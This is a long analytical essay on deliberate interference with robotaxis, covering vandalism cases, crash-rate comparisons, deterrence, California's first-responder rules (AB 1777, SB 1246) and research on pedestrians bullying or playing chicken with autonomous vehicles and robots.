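The early attacks in Arizona endangered people as well as vehicles, because Waymo still had test drivers on board. In one incident described in the Arizona Republic's 2018 investigation, which produced the Chandler count, a man pointed a revolver at one of the vans.

The best-known attack in San Francisco came in February 2024, when a Lunar New Year crowd in Chinatown destroyed an empty car (Mollman, 2024, *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi*). Someone set it alight with fireworks. Prosecutors accused a teenager of vandalism (techyes, *A 14-year-old is charged in fire...*).

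The tire-slashing that June led to a much faster arrest. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Makes Arrest in Serial Vandalism Case Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that officers found the suspect's overdue rental car the same day the company reported the damage. Ronaile Burton, who was inside, allegedly slashed its tires and those of the tow truck that had come to collect it. The San Francisco District Attorney charged Burton with 17 counts of felony vandalism, and Burton pleaded not guilty.

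Demonstrators in Los Angeles wrecked Waymos worth at least $600,000 in total in June 2025, according to Saleem's *LA Protesters Just Destroyed Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars*. The figure is rough, and the article, written during the unrest, at first wrongly reported that protesters had summoned the cars. Waymo also restricted its service in Los Angeles and San Francisco, Heise's *Vandalism* reported. The Justice Department (2026) later announced that Ismael Vega had been sentenced to 37 months in prison, not for attacking Waymos but for throwing rocks and burning debris at police officers on 8 June.

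Attacks continued in 2026. Los Angeles police arrested a man in July after a bystander filmed an attack on a Waymo in East Hollywood, according to MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026). Maxwell's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo burned in San Francisco a week earlier after driving through a lit firework, so that fire should not be counted as an attack.

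Sentences for attacking robotaxis are harder to find than charges, but ordinary law already allows long prison terms. A felony vandalism count in California can bring up to three years in custody. Under federal law, maliciously damaging property used in interstate commerce carries five to 20 years in prison per count. The Justice Department brought that charge against a man accused of burning Tesla property in Mesa, Arizona, and it would probably also apply to burning a robotaxi.

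Tangermann writes that cleaning up after the Denver eggings cost Waymo roughly $2,000 in total, which is less than $70 per incident if it covers all 30. A blow to a sensor can be far more expensive. Teoh and colleagues note that driverless vehicles carry costly sensors in exposed places, where a very minor impact can disable the whole vehicle.

### Robotaxis and human drivers

Supporters of a specific offence can argue that stopping robotaxis leads to deaths even when it damages nothing, because each robotaxi might have been replacing a more dangerous human driver. The number of deaths depends on how much safer the cars are, and there are two recent estimates of that.

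| | Waymo's own analysis | Teoh and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publisher | The operator | Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–24 |
| Human baseline | Police-reported crashes, adjusted for where Waymo drives and for unreported injuries | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas |
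| Injury crashes | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer injury crashes | 35% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police |

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, regardless of fault. For crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, the rates are 0.01 and 0.21. Waymo chose to adjust the human injury rate upward because nearly a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The adjustment is reasonable, but it widens the gap in Waymo's favor.

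The IIHS researchers made no such correction. As IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains, they read descriptions of 977 incidents involving several companies' vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos. The judgments were subjective and the sample was small, especially in Austin, where Waymo's crash rate came out 4 percent higher than the human rate. Still, two quite different methods gave almost the same result for injuries. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) also reviewed 78 serious crashes, most of which Waymo probably could not have prevented, and found them consistent with the company's claims.

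Both estimates depend on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Its competitors do not publish theirs, so nobody can do the same sum for them.

### What a lost mile costs

Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. With about 4,000 cars, that is 1,000 miles per car per week, or roughly 6 miles an hour averaged around the clock. A ten-minute stop therefore prevents about one mile of driving on average.

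By Waymo's figures, its cars avoid 3.10 injury crashes per million miles (3.77 minus 0.67). At that rate, a stop that prevents one mile of driving means 0.0000031 fewer injury crashes are avoided (3.10 ÷ 1,000,000), and longer interruptions increase that number.

| Interruption | Miles lost | Injury crashes forgone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One car stopped for ten minutes | 1 | 0.000003 |
| One car out of service for a day | 143 | 0.0004 |
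| 900 cars, roughly the Los Angeles fleet, withdrawn for a day | 129,000 | 0.4 |
| Six burned cars not replaced for a year | 313,000 | 1 |

It would take about 320,000 ten-minute stops to lose the driving that would have prevented one injury crash. Safe Street Rebel would need almost 90 years to make that many stops if it put traffic cones on ten cars every night.

Even these numbers are probably too high, because they assume that a human would have driven every lost mile. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California have no rider on board. If human drivers replaced only the miles with riders, the 3.10 would fall to about 1.3. But a car loses more than a mile if someone stops it at a busy time, and Waymo's figures for San Francisco imply a gap of 6.04. Adjustments of this size are too small to make the argument from lost miles succeed.

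The danger to traffic behind the car is more serious. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos ran into the back of other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often. Waymo's own data include 88 rear-end crashes that caused injuries, about half of its total injury crashes. Someone who makes a robotaxi brake hard, or leaves it standing in a fast lane, risks causing the kind of crash that driverless cars have done least to reduce. No published figure shows how many of these crashes began with deliberate interference. But if one such stop in 10,000 injured somebody in the traffic behind, the harm would be about 30 times that from the lost mile.

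Passengers can also suffer badly during a short stop. The ten-minute attack on Sherman Watson prevented about a mile of driving, but he thought he was going to die.

Interference could harm safety most by delaying the whole service. Waymo plans to add about 16,000 cars by the end of 2027. If they drove as much and as safely as its present fleet, and replaced human driving mile for mile, they would prevent about 50 injury crashes a week. Delaying all the new cars by a week would do as much harm as stopping one car for ten minutes 16 million times.

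However, there is little sign that interference causes such delays. Waymo restricted its service after the Los Angeles fires and then kept expanding. The companies' own failures have set them back much more. Cruise took its cars off the road after one of them injured a pedestrian, and Waymo suspended all its freeway service in May 2026 because of trouble in construction zones, Barmann writes. A campaign that frightened riders away permanently, or persuaded a city to ban the cars, could still have a large effect on safety. But if a protest changed voters' or officials' minds, it would be odd to count their decision as damage done by the protester.

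Safety is a strong reason to punish someone who blocks a live traffic lane or traps a passenger, but a very weak reason to punish someone who interferes with an empty car at the side of a quiet road.

### Certainty and severity

A penalty also has to prevent some of the harm. The main review of the evidence, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, found much more consistent evidence that a higher chance of getting caught deters crime than that a longer sentence does. Nagin concluded that making long prison terms even longer deters little crime.

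Much of the best evidence on deterrence concerns police presence. After a bomb destroyed a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires in 1994, the authorities posted police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions across the city. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) found that car theft fell by about 75 percent on the guarded blocks and hardly changed a block or two away. The thieves were presumably reacting to officers they could see, since the penalty for stealing a car was the same on every block.

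Nagin's review has limits here. It draws mostly on research into ordinary crimes such as theft, not protests or attacks on machines, and it covers the chance of arrest more than what happens in court. People also respond to the risk they believe they face, which may differ greatly from the actual risk. And a finding about adding years to a long sentence does not show that a first, small penalty for something previously legal would have no effect.

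A legislature that wants fewer attacks on robotaxis would therefore gain little by raising the maximum sentence for burning one, which is already 20 years under federal law. Penalizing more of the offenders might help. A modest fine that police regularly impose would probably deter more people from throwing eggs at robotaxis or putting cones on them than a jail term that police almost never seek.

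The threat of punishment will not deter some people. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) alleges that Walker Reed Quinn carried out his four attacks while on release in other felony cases, one of which also involved damage to a Waymo. He had already learned that attacking these cars could lead to arrest. Prosecutors asked the court to hold him until trial, which would protect the cars from him whether or not the threat of punishment deters him. Crowds are also hard to deter, because each person in them can reasonably expect the police to arrest somebody else.

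### Cars that film their attackers

Robotaxis seem well suited to deterrence through the certainty of being caught, since every car has cameras. In Burton's case, the best example, the cars filmed all 17 incidents that led to charges, and the police made an arrest within three days of the first.

Cameras alone tend to have a modest effect, though. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh, Farrington and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 40 years of research and found that crime fell by about 13 percent where authorities installed cameras. The effect was strongest in car parks, and cameras had no significant effect on violent crime. This suggests that a robotaxi's cameras may deter people from slashing its tires more than from attacking a passenger in anger.

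A recording leads to punishment only if someone recognises the person in it. In San Francisco, a burglar rode to and from the crime in a Waymo with 29 cameras, and the police had still made no arrest when Hughes (2026) described the case in *Burglary Suspect Makes A Clean Getaway In A Waymo*. The operator also has to report the incident and hand over the video, which Serve usually chooses not to do and Waymo refused to do for Watson.

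Prosecutors also need a crime to charge. Police in Denver have photos and video of the man who eggs Waymos but don't know his name. More importantly, the district attorney's spokesman said, "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed." Prosecutors are still collecting evidence of damage and working with the city's lawyers to find a way to stop him. An offence of hindering a robotaxi would have let the city fine him for each of the 30 or so incidents. But he also blocks the street, so an existing law may cover his conduct.

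The cars' cameras also film people who aren't interfering with them, and Los Angeles police have used Waymo footage to help solve crimes unrelated to the cars, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. The newspaper also reports that some protesters see the cars as "surveillance cameras on wheels" and that this is partly why people attack them. If so, filming more to deter attacks could also provoke some.

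Passengers are on camera as well. In July 2026 Waymo contacted police in San Mateo, California, about teenagers who were allegedly drinking and shooting water-bead guns from one of its cars. Police1's *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* (2026) reported that the car waited in a parking lot until officers arrived. Many people would want a taxi driver to call the police about passengers shooting at strangers, but a taxi driver does not usually keep video of the whole ride, and a company that can deliver its customers to the police could do it for less serious reasons.

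Waymo's cars film about 4 million miles of driving a week, while published counts of interference each cover a few dozen incidents. A company doesn't need to keep most of that footage to catch the people responsible. A law could make operators save the minutes around an attack, give a copy to any passenger who was inside, and delete the rest quickly unless a court orders otherwise. Watson would then have received his video whether or not Waymo wanted to press charges.

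## Whether bystanders notice failures that companies and officials miss

A bystander who stops a robotaxi does some good if the car is causing harm and the company has not noticed or cannot act in time. San Francisco's long record of robotaxi failures suggests that people on the street notice them quickly, but they have rarely been able to do much about them, mostly because the cars had already stopped.

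### Robotaxis in the way of fire crews

By 2023, San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, write that nobody had definitively shown that any of these incidents hurt anyone. But the cars delayed crews and distracted them from the emergency. Eleven of the incidents happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district where emergency crews are unusually busy.

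People in San Francisco reported stalled cars by calling 911. In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority cited a series of these calls when it asked the state's utilities commission to reject Waymo's plan for citywide commercial service. The stops appeared to last from minutes to hours. The agency thought the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, because most came late at night, when few people were around to notice, and because many people would not think to call 911 about a stalled car.

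The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), which quotes the agency's letter, reports that the department learned of immobilised cars only through social media and news reports. This is good evidence that bystanders notice failures that officials miss. The companies presumably knew about most of the stops, since their staff had to get the cars moving, but they did not have to report the stops to the department.

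### The power outage of December 2025

On the evening of 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation left a third of San Francisco without power, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes. The Office of Senator Dave Cortese reported this as about 1,500 stalled vehicles, but Gioino puts the fleet at 800 to 1,000 cars, so many must have stopped more than once. Waymo told the utilities commission that some of the stops may have had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge or a stationary vehicle ahead.

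City officials noticed the problem almost immediately. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing on 2 March 2026 that dispatchers had received multiple reports about the cars, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Lurie instead texted Waymo's chief executive, writing at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire on Grant Avenue, and he kept texting over the next three hours, Mass Transit (2026) reports.

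At least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services that night, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA). They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually, and first responders retrieved at least two of them. Carroll complained that her city's responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. Waymo apologised for the disruption and agreed with the city that the company was relying too much on first responders to remove disabled vehicles.

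Waymo already knew that its cars had stopped, because it was receiving more requests for remote assistance than its staff could handle promptly. Anyone on Grant Avenue could see which car had a fire truck behind it, but the staff probably could not tell that from the requests. A bystander can therefore help even when the company knows about a fault, by telling it which car to deal with first, but only if someone at the company answers the call.

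Outside researchers had also foreseen the danger. In 2024, Koopman and Widen described a group of robotaxis stranded in an incident attributed to an overloaded mobile phone network near a concert. They asked what would happen if an earthquake cut off communications or the power to traffic lights.

### The Fourth of July jams

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for a fireworks show. Some spent over three hours stuck behind Waymos on the way home, according to *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026). More than 30 of the cars had got stuck in the show's only parking area and blocked parking for hours, according to *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (KQED, 2026).

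The problem was obvious to people nearby. Dave Guingona, who spent two hours in the traffic, said that people got out of their cars and yelled at the Waymos "because there were no drivers", Gazetteer SF reported. The yelling did not help. Some of the cars ran out of battery while idling and had to be towed, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026). Waymo's roadside team cleared others. The company blamed extreme congestion and unplanned road closures, so its cars may have been stuck in a jam as well as causing one.

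Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that when several robotaxis travel in a line and the first one gets stuck, "the rest turn into paperweights". If he is right, someone who could move the first car might free all of them. But even a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into and move a robotaxi stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City in August 2025.

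The ambulance crew in December and the drivers in July needed a way to move the robotaxis in front of them, or to reach someone who could. A right to stop robotaxis would not have helped them, because the cars were already stationary.

Being able to stop a robotaxi matters when it is still heading toward a hazard. In Atlanta, one Waymo drove into floodwater and another drove past police cars at an active crime scene. Other robotaxis have dragged downed power lines along a street and driven through a construction zone into wet concrete. A bystander might have seen any of these incidents coming, but the accounts do not mention anyone stopping the car.

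### What Cruise told regulators

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Koopman and Widen write that its software then lost track of her and the car pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible for a driverless car. In this case it was disastrous, because the software had missed something that anyone standing beside the car might have seen. A bystander might have kept the car in place by standing in front of it, but she would have had very little time and no particular reason to expect that it was about to move again.

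Bystanders could have been more useful as witnesses. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation writes that the Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash. Cruise had allegedly paused its video before the part that showed the dragging. A passer-by's phone video, or a statement from someone who saw the whole crash, would have let the department check the company's version.

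Cruise never regained its permit to operate without a human driver, and General Motors later stopped funding it. The case shows why regulators need information that does not pass through the operator first. But witnesses can provide that information without touching the car, so the case better supports protecting people who film and report robotaxis than letting them stop the cars.

### Police notices and hotlines

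California has since given its police and emergency services several new powers over driverless cars. Many come from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), which Assemblymember Phil Ting changed so that police would issue companies notices instead of tickets.

Since July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. The officer leaves the notice in the car, with the registration and insurance papers. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to give it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, or 24 hours if the officer has marked the car's driving as a clear danger.

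The company therefore forwards the complaint against itself to the department. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation points out that the police do not have to send the department a copy, and that it is unclear how they could check whether the notice arrived. The state has also set no penalty for companies that receive a notice. After what happened with Cruise, it would be sensible for the police to send the department a copy directly.

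AB 1777 also requires each company to run an emergency hotline and answer it within 30 seconds. Each car needs a two-way voice link that lets a nearby official reach a remote employee just as quickly. The employee must be able to immobilise the car, make it move as the official directs, or let the official move it. Had these rules applied in December, the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold should have waited no more than 30 seconds. The rules took effect on 1 July, according to GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026), three days before the fireworks, but they evidently did not prevent the jams.

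Officials can also send a company an emergency geofencing message, which tells it to keep its cars out of an area or remove them from it. The company has two minutes to pass the instruction on to its fleet, but a car boxed in by traffic still cannot leave. After officials notify a company that they want to start using these messages, it has up to 30 business days to give them the necessary information, so a fire department that waits until a fire to ask may be too late.

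### What SB 1246 adds in 2028

Senate Bill 1246, which CalMatters lists as chapter 1021 of California's 2026 statutes, takes effect in July 2028. Its final text requires companies to send a technician immediately if an official or a 911 centre asks for one. They must also do so when notified that a car is immobilised and needs help on the spot, or is blocking traffic or creating a hazard. If a shared fault disables much of a fleet, the company must tell the affected cities where its cars are.

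The law sets no deadline for the technician to arrive. An earlier version would have given companies five minutes to remove a drivable car obstructing the road, and 30 minutes if it needed towing or staff on site. According to a committee analysis available through CalMatters, traffic was too unpredictable for fixed limits. The final law leaves the Department of Motor Vehicles to write guidelines on reasonable response times.

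Not every car needs a manual override. Waymo's cars already have one, and existing law gives police and firefighters access to it in an emergency. Zoox builds cars without a steering wheel. For a commercial vehicle without manual controls, remote staff must be able to turn it off, move it as an official directs, or put it in neutral so that the official can push it. If none of this works, the company has to send a technician or a tow truck.

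The remote option depends on a working wireless connection. SB 1246 requires companies to secure enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they expect to need at once. But it excuses them from responding immediately if a wider phone network failure outside their direct control cuts off the cars. That could easily happen in an earthquake, when a stranded robotaxi might do the most harm.

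A company can face a civil penalty of up to $5,000 each time it fails to send a technician as required. A larger penalty, of up to $10,000, applies when a car obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes, but according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the 30 minutes begin when an official asks for a technician. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes and the dispatcher needs 15 minutes to get through to the company, only 25 minutes count and this penalty does not apply. The court can also consider circumstances beyond the company's control.

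### A federal bill for first responders

The Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin published a bill in July 2026 that would set similar rules nationwide. Companies would have to answer a hotline within 30 seconds and comply with geofence notices within two minutes. Notices could last up to 72 hours, and officials could extend them if the danger continued. KQED reports that the bill provides no money for training first responders, although Mullin recognises this is a problem. Waymo said it supports efforts to standardise how companies work with first responders.

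The same month, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, warned developers in a letter that an autonomous vehicle that cannot safely interact with first responders "is a danger to the general public". But the letter sets no performance standard, and in it the agency only asks companies to bring their solutions to meetings, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

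None of these measures lets an ordinary passer-by order a robotaxi to stop or move. California's definition of an emergency response official includes dispatchers, police officers and first responders. In 2028, traffic and parking officers will also gain the power to ask for a technician. Everyone else can call 911, but then depends on the dispatcher getting through to the company.

SB 1246 may give the public one way to make a company respond to an obstruction. A company has to send a technician when it receives notice of an obstruction "electronically or otherwise", and the law does not specify who must give that notice. A call from a passer-by might count, though a court may have to decide.

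Mullin's bill could also help the public indirectly. Companies would have to write guides explaining how responders can move, disable and tow their vehicles, and the government would have to publish each guide online within ten days of receiving it. A bystander near a stalled robotaxi could then look up how to disable it, but so could a vandal, and the bill would not give either of them permission to do so.

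### People who help stuck robots

Many people with no official role will help a robot in trouble. In *With a Little Help of Humans*, Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss (2022) observed passers-by in Tallinn, Estonia, helping to free delivery robots stuck in the snow.

*The Autonomous City Explorer* (Bauer et al., 2009) describes an experiment in Munich that tested whether people would give a robot directions. The robot had no map or satellite positioning. By asking pedestrians the way, it travelled 1.5 kilometres from the Technical University's campus to Marienplatz, the city's central square.

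These studies are evidence that strangers are often willing to help, but they provide much less evidence about whether strangers can judge when a machine is about to cause harm. A delivery robot stuck in a snowdrift obviously has a problem, and freeing it unnecessarily would do almost no harm. A person who sees a robotaxi approaching a hole has to guess whether its software has detected the hole. If she guesses wrong and stops the car, she may delay a passenger or cause a crash behind it.

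### Right stops and wrong stops

An example with invented figures shows how much the accuracy of these guesses matters. Suppose bystanders encounter robotaxis 1,000 times, and in 20 of those encounters the car has a fault that makes stopping it the right thing to do. Bystanders stop 80 percent of the faulty cars and 5 percent of the sound ones:

- Right stops: 20 × 0.80 = 16
- Wrong stops: 980 × 0.05 = 49

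The bystanders make the right choice in about 95 percent of encounters, yet three-quarters of their stops are mistakes. Cars that work properly far outnumber faulty ones, so even a small error rate produces many wrong stops.

Whether the public should stop cars then depends on the benefit of each right stop, *B*, and the harm of each wrong one, *C*. Stopping cars does more good than harm when 16*B* is greater than 49*C*, which means *B* must be more than about three times *C*. If a wrong stop delays one passenger by ten minutes, a right stop has to save the equivalent of about half an hour. Preventing a serious injury would easily meet that test, but sparing a few drivers a short delay might not.

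The result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Faulty cars per 1,000 encounters | Faulty cars stopped | Sound cars stopped | Right stops | Wrong stops | Wrong stops per right stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 80% | 5% | 16 | 49 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 40% | 5% | 8 | 49 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 80% | 1% | 16 | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 80% | 5% | 1.6 | 49.9 | 31 |
| 2 | 80% | 1% | 1.6 | 10 | 6.2 |

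The last column also gives the break-even point. In the fourth row, for instance, a correct stop has to prevent 31 times as much harm as a wrong one causes.

The real rates are probably far below any of these. If people stopped one in 20 of the robotaxis they met that were working properly, Waymo could not complete the more than a million rides a month it does in California. If one encounter in 50 involved a dangerous fault, its cars would surely crash much more often than they do.

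To find the break-even point, a regulator only needs to know how many wrong stops bystanders make for each right one, not how many encounters there are. If bystanders made eight right stops and 24 wrong ones in a million encounters, the ratio would again be three wrong stops to one right one. A regulator could therefore collect video of every stop a bystander caused and have independent reviewers judge whether each one was right. The companies should not judge the stops themselves, because they have an interest in calling them unnecessary.

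California's new reports on immobilised cars will supply some of this information. Companies have to record how long each car was stopped, whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle, and whether several cars stopped at once. But the California Assembly Committee on Transportation explains that the reports cover only cars in a traffic lane that somebody had to retrieve or drive away. For the December outage, they would probably have included many of the 63 or more cars that people retrieved, but left out most of the 1,593 stops. They would also leave out incidents in which a man stands in front of a robotaxi for a minute and then lets it go.

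Reviewers would also need to know what the company's staff were doing at the time. Stopping a faulty car helps only if the staff had missed the fault or could not have dealt with it soon enough. If they would have caught half of the 16 faulty cars in time, bystanders would deserve credit for only eight, and the break-even point would rise to about six.

Complaints could show how good the public's judgment is without anyone having to stop a car. As part of an investigation that covers Waymo's driving in school zones, federal investigators have asked the company how many complaints about incidents it received from witnesses and bystanders. A regulator could ask for every such complaint and check it against the car's records. Rep. Kevin Mullin has proposed a separate bill that would make companies report unplanned stops and their effects on first responders.

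Any count of bystander stops should put protests and pranks in a separate category. Safe Street Rebel chose cars that were working properly, so a few busy nights of coning could produce more unneeded stops than a year of honest mistakes. Including those stops would make bystanders look much less reliable than they are when trying to prevent harm.

The harm from wrongly stopping a vehicle also depends on the road, so bystanders whose judgment is good enough to help overall on a quiet street could do more harm than good in a fast lane.

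Mistaken phone calls cause much less disruption than mistaken stops. If the 49 wrong stops were instead one-minute calls, they would take up 49 minutes of staff time and delay no passengers. This is a reason to give the public a number to call. But Waymo could not keep up with 31 calls from the city during the power outage, and a line open to everyone would receive many more. The company would need enough staff to keep the public's calls from delaying the fire department's.

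## Designing machines that give way to bystanders

A bystander can stop a robotaxi only because its developers made it give way to people. This caution lets people halt a car rolling toward an open manhole, but it also lets them hold up a stranger's ride for fun. Developers can make their machines harder to exploit, but the obvious ways of doing so also make the machines harder to stop when something is wrong.

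### The crossing game

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), the urban planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball compares crossing the street to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Pedestrians usually give way to cars today, even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose from a collision and the driver may be drunk or inattentive. A driverless car is neither, so Millard-Ball expects pedestrians to walk out in front of it whenever it has room to brake.

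In symbols, a pedestrian steps out if *b* > *qC* + *df*, where:

- *b* is the benefit of going first, usually a few seconds saved;
- *q* is the chance that the car does not stop;
- *C* is the harm to her if it hits her;
- *d* is the chance that the police catch her crossing illegally;
- *f* is the fine.

Suppose going first saves her 10 seconds, and a collision would be as bad for her as losing 10 million seconds, or nearly four months. If one driver in 100,000 would fail to stop, her expected loss from going first is 100 seconds, so she waits. If the car always stops, *q* is zero and only a legal penalty could deter her. A fine as unpleasant as losing an hour would then do so only if the police caught more than one in 360 such crossings.

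*Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) models a pedestrian who fears a jaywalking penalty. As her fear grows, the strategies in which she sometimes crosses disappear, until she always waits. The model does not show how large a real fine would have to be to have this effect. For someone who stops a car on purpose, the gain *b* may also be worth much more than ten seconds, since it could be publicity for a cause, a laugh with friends or a passenger's phone number.

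Millard-Ball saw some benefit in this. He expected driverless cars to be slow in dense city centres, which might lead people to walk and cycle instead. Cities could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalkers, or redesign their centres for pedestrians and keep the cars at the edges.

### Whether pedestrians take advantage

Surveys support Millard-Ball's prediction better than observations do. In a survey by Zhao and colleagues, summarised in *Wait or cross?* (2026), 493 people in Australia said they were more willing to make risky crossings in front of automated vehicles than in front of human drivers, and thought it less dangerous. But people do not always act as they say they would. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) reviews the research and finds mixed results, with one study finding no discernible difference in how pedestrians dealt with the two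 kinds of vehicle.

Some pedestrians are more hesitant than the crossing game implies. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) examined 23 cases in which a pedestrian hesitated in front of a car turning left. Nine involved automated vehicles, although relatively few vehicles in the data were automated. The automated cars moved so smoothly that pedestrians may have been unable to tell whether the cars would yield.

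*Defense Against the Dark Cars* (Moore, Currano and colleagues, 2020) describes how people deliberately obstructed cars that only looked driverless. The researchers fitted ordinary cars with fake laser sensors and "Driverless Vehicle" signs, and hid the driver under a costume that looked like a car seat. In five studies over four years in three countries, they saw ten cases of "griefing", a term from online gaming for harassing other players. The behaviour ranged from playful to aggressive. This is far from the constant obstruction that the crossing game predicts, but people on those streets had little chance to learn how the cars would respond to being obstructed.

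Obstruction could spread as people copy each other. Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, cite research showing that pedestrians are more likely to break the law after seeing someone else do it, and take less care when crossing in groups. They also warned, several years before the San Francisco cone campaign, that people might step in front of driverless cars to make them stop or change route.

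### A robot that escapes from children

Sidewalk robots move slowly among people, which makes them easy targets. Researchers in Osaka sent a remotely operated robot, Robovie 2, around a shopping complex. It politely asked anyone in its way to step aside, and went in the opposite direction if they refused. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* reports that groups of unsupervised children blocked it on purpose, and that some then kicked, punched and shook it. A Japanese-language paper, *子供たちの引き起こす「ロボットいじめ行動」の回避*, reports 117 persistent attacks by children.

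A friendlier, more humanlike design may not protect a robot from attack. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) cites earlier research in which people felt more empathy for robots with humanlike features. But when researchers interviewed the children who had attacked the robot in Osaka, 74 percent described it as humanlike, and half believed that they were causing it stress or pain.

The Osaka researchers had more success with avoidance. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that estimates the chance of abuse and moves the robot away before the abuse starts. The estimate depends on how long the interaction has lasted, how crowded the area is, and whether the people nearby are taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. If the risk is high, the robot heads for a taller person or a crowd, where an adult may intervene. The system reduced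 abuse in a real shopping mall.

The same rule would be a poor one for a delivery robot that people may need to stop. Someone sitting in a wheelchair is usually shorter than 1.4 metres, so the robot might mistake her for a child and retreat while she was trying to move it off a curb ramp. An operator could instead use the predictions to choose quieter routes.

### Cars that push back

Yielding too readily can be dangerous as well as slow. Rasouli and Tsotsos describe a driver so hesitant at stop and yield signs that she had four accidents in four years. She was not legally at fault in any of them, and in three another driver hit her from behind. A car that pedestrians can stop at will may also brake where the drivers behind it don't expect it to.

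Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a car that retaliates. In each of the 20 rounds of an online game, the player's car and a computer-controlled car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and the car that started closer had the right of way. Players earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took.

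For 18 players, the computer's car always backed off to avoid a collision. For the other 37, it backed off until the player bullied it. In the next round, it drove onto the bridge first and went slowly enough to delay the player by about 18 seconds, which limited the player's pay to two cents. The researchers call this a Stackelberg punishment, the strategy that gives the car its best result while limiting the other player's reward to a chosen level.

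About 85 percent of players in each group bullied the car at least once. Most of the players it punished stopped after a few rounds, while the others tended to continue. In the group facing the retaliating car, 73 percent called their own driving fair, compared with 32 percent in the group facing the submissive one.

The punishment worked because each player met the same car 20 times. A robotaxi might never meet the same pedestrian again, so the operator would have to recognise people across its fleet and record what they had done. That would take a lot of surveillance to save a few seconds, and a car that went slowly on purpose would also delay its own passenger and everyone behind it.

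A car could instead try to deter a pedestrian during a single encounter. Charles Fox suggested to the British law commissions that automated vehicles needed a "credible threat", and he has since helped test one on a real vehicle. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026), the vehicle repeatedly chooses between going fast and going slow as it and the pedestrian approach the same spot. It becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer, but there is always some chance that it will not.

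Twenty-seven people each crossed in front of the vehicle 20 times. For safety, its top speed was 0.2 metres per second, less than half a mile an hour, and participants had to take tiny steps to slow them down too. A person in the vehicle held a switch that cut power to the motors when released. When the pedestrian and vehicle were on course to meet, the pedestrian went first 57 percent of the time and the vehicle 43 percent.

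The participants behaved as if avoiding a collision were worth only three seconds of their time. Soni and Fox would expect people in real traffic to value it at something like millions of seconds. The participants may have known that the vehicle could not really hurt them. Or they may have mainly been avoiding the discomfort of having a vehicle come too close, which would help developers because a car could cause that discomfort without hitting anyone. But the trial did not include a vehicle that always gave way, so it cannot show how much the threat helped.

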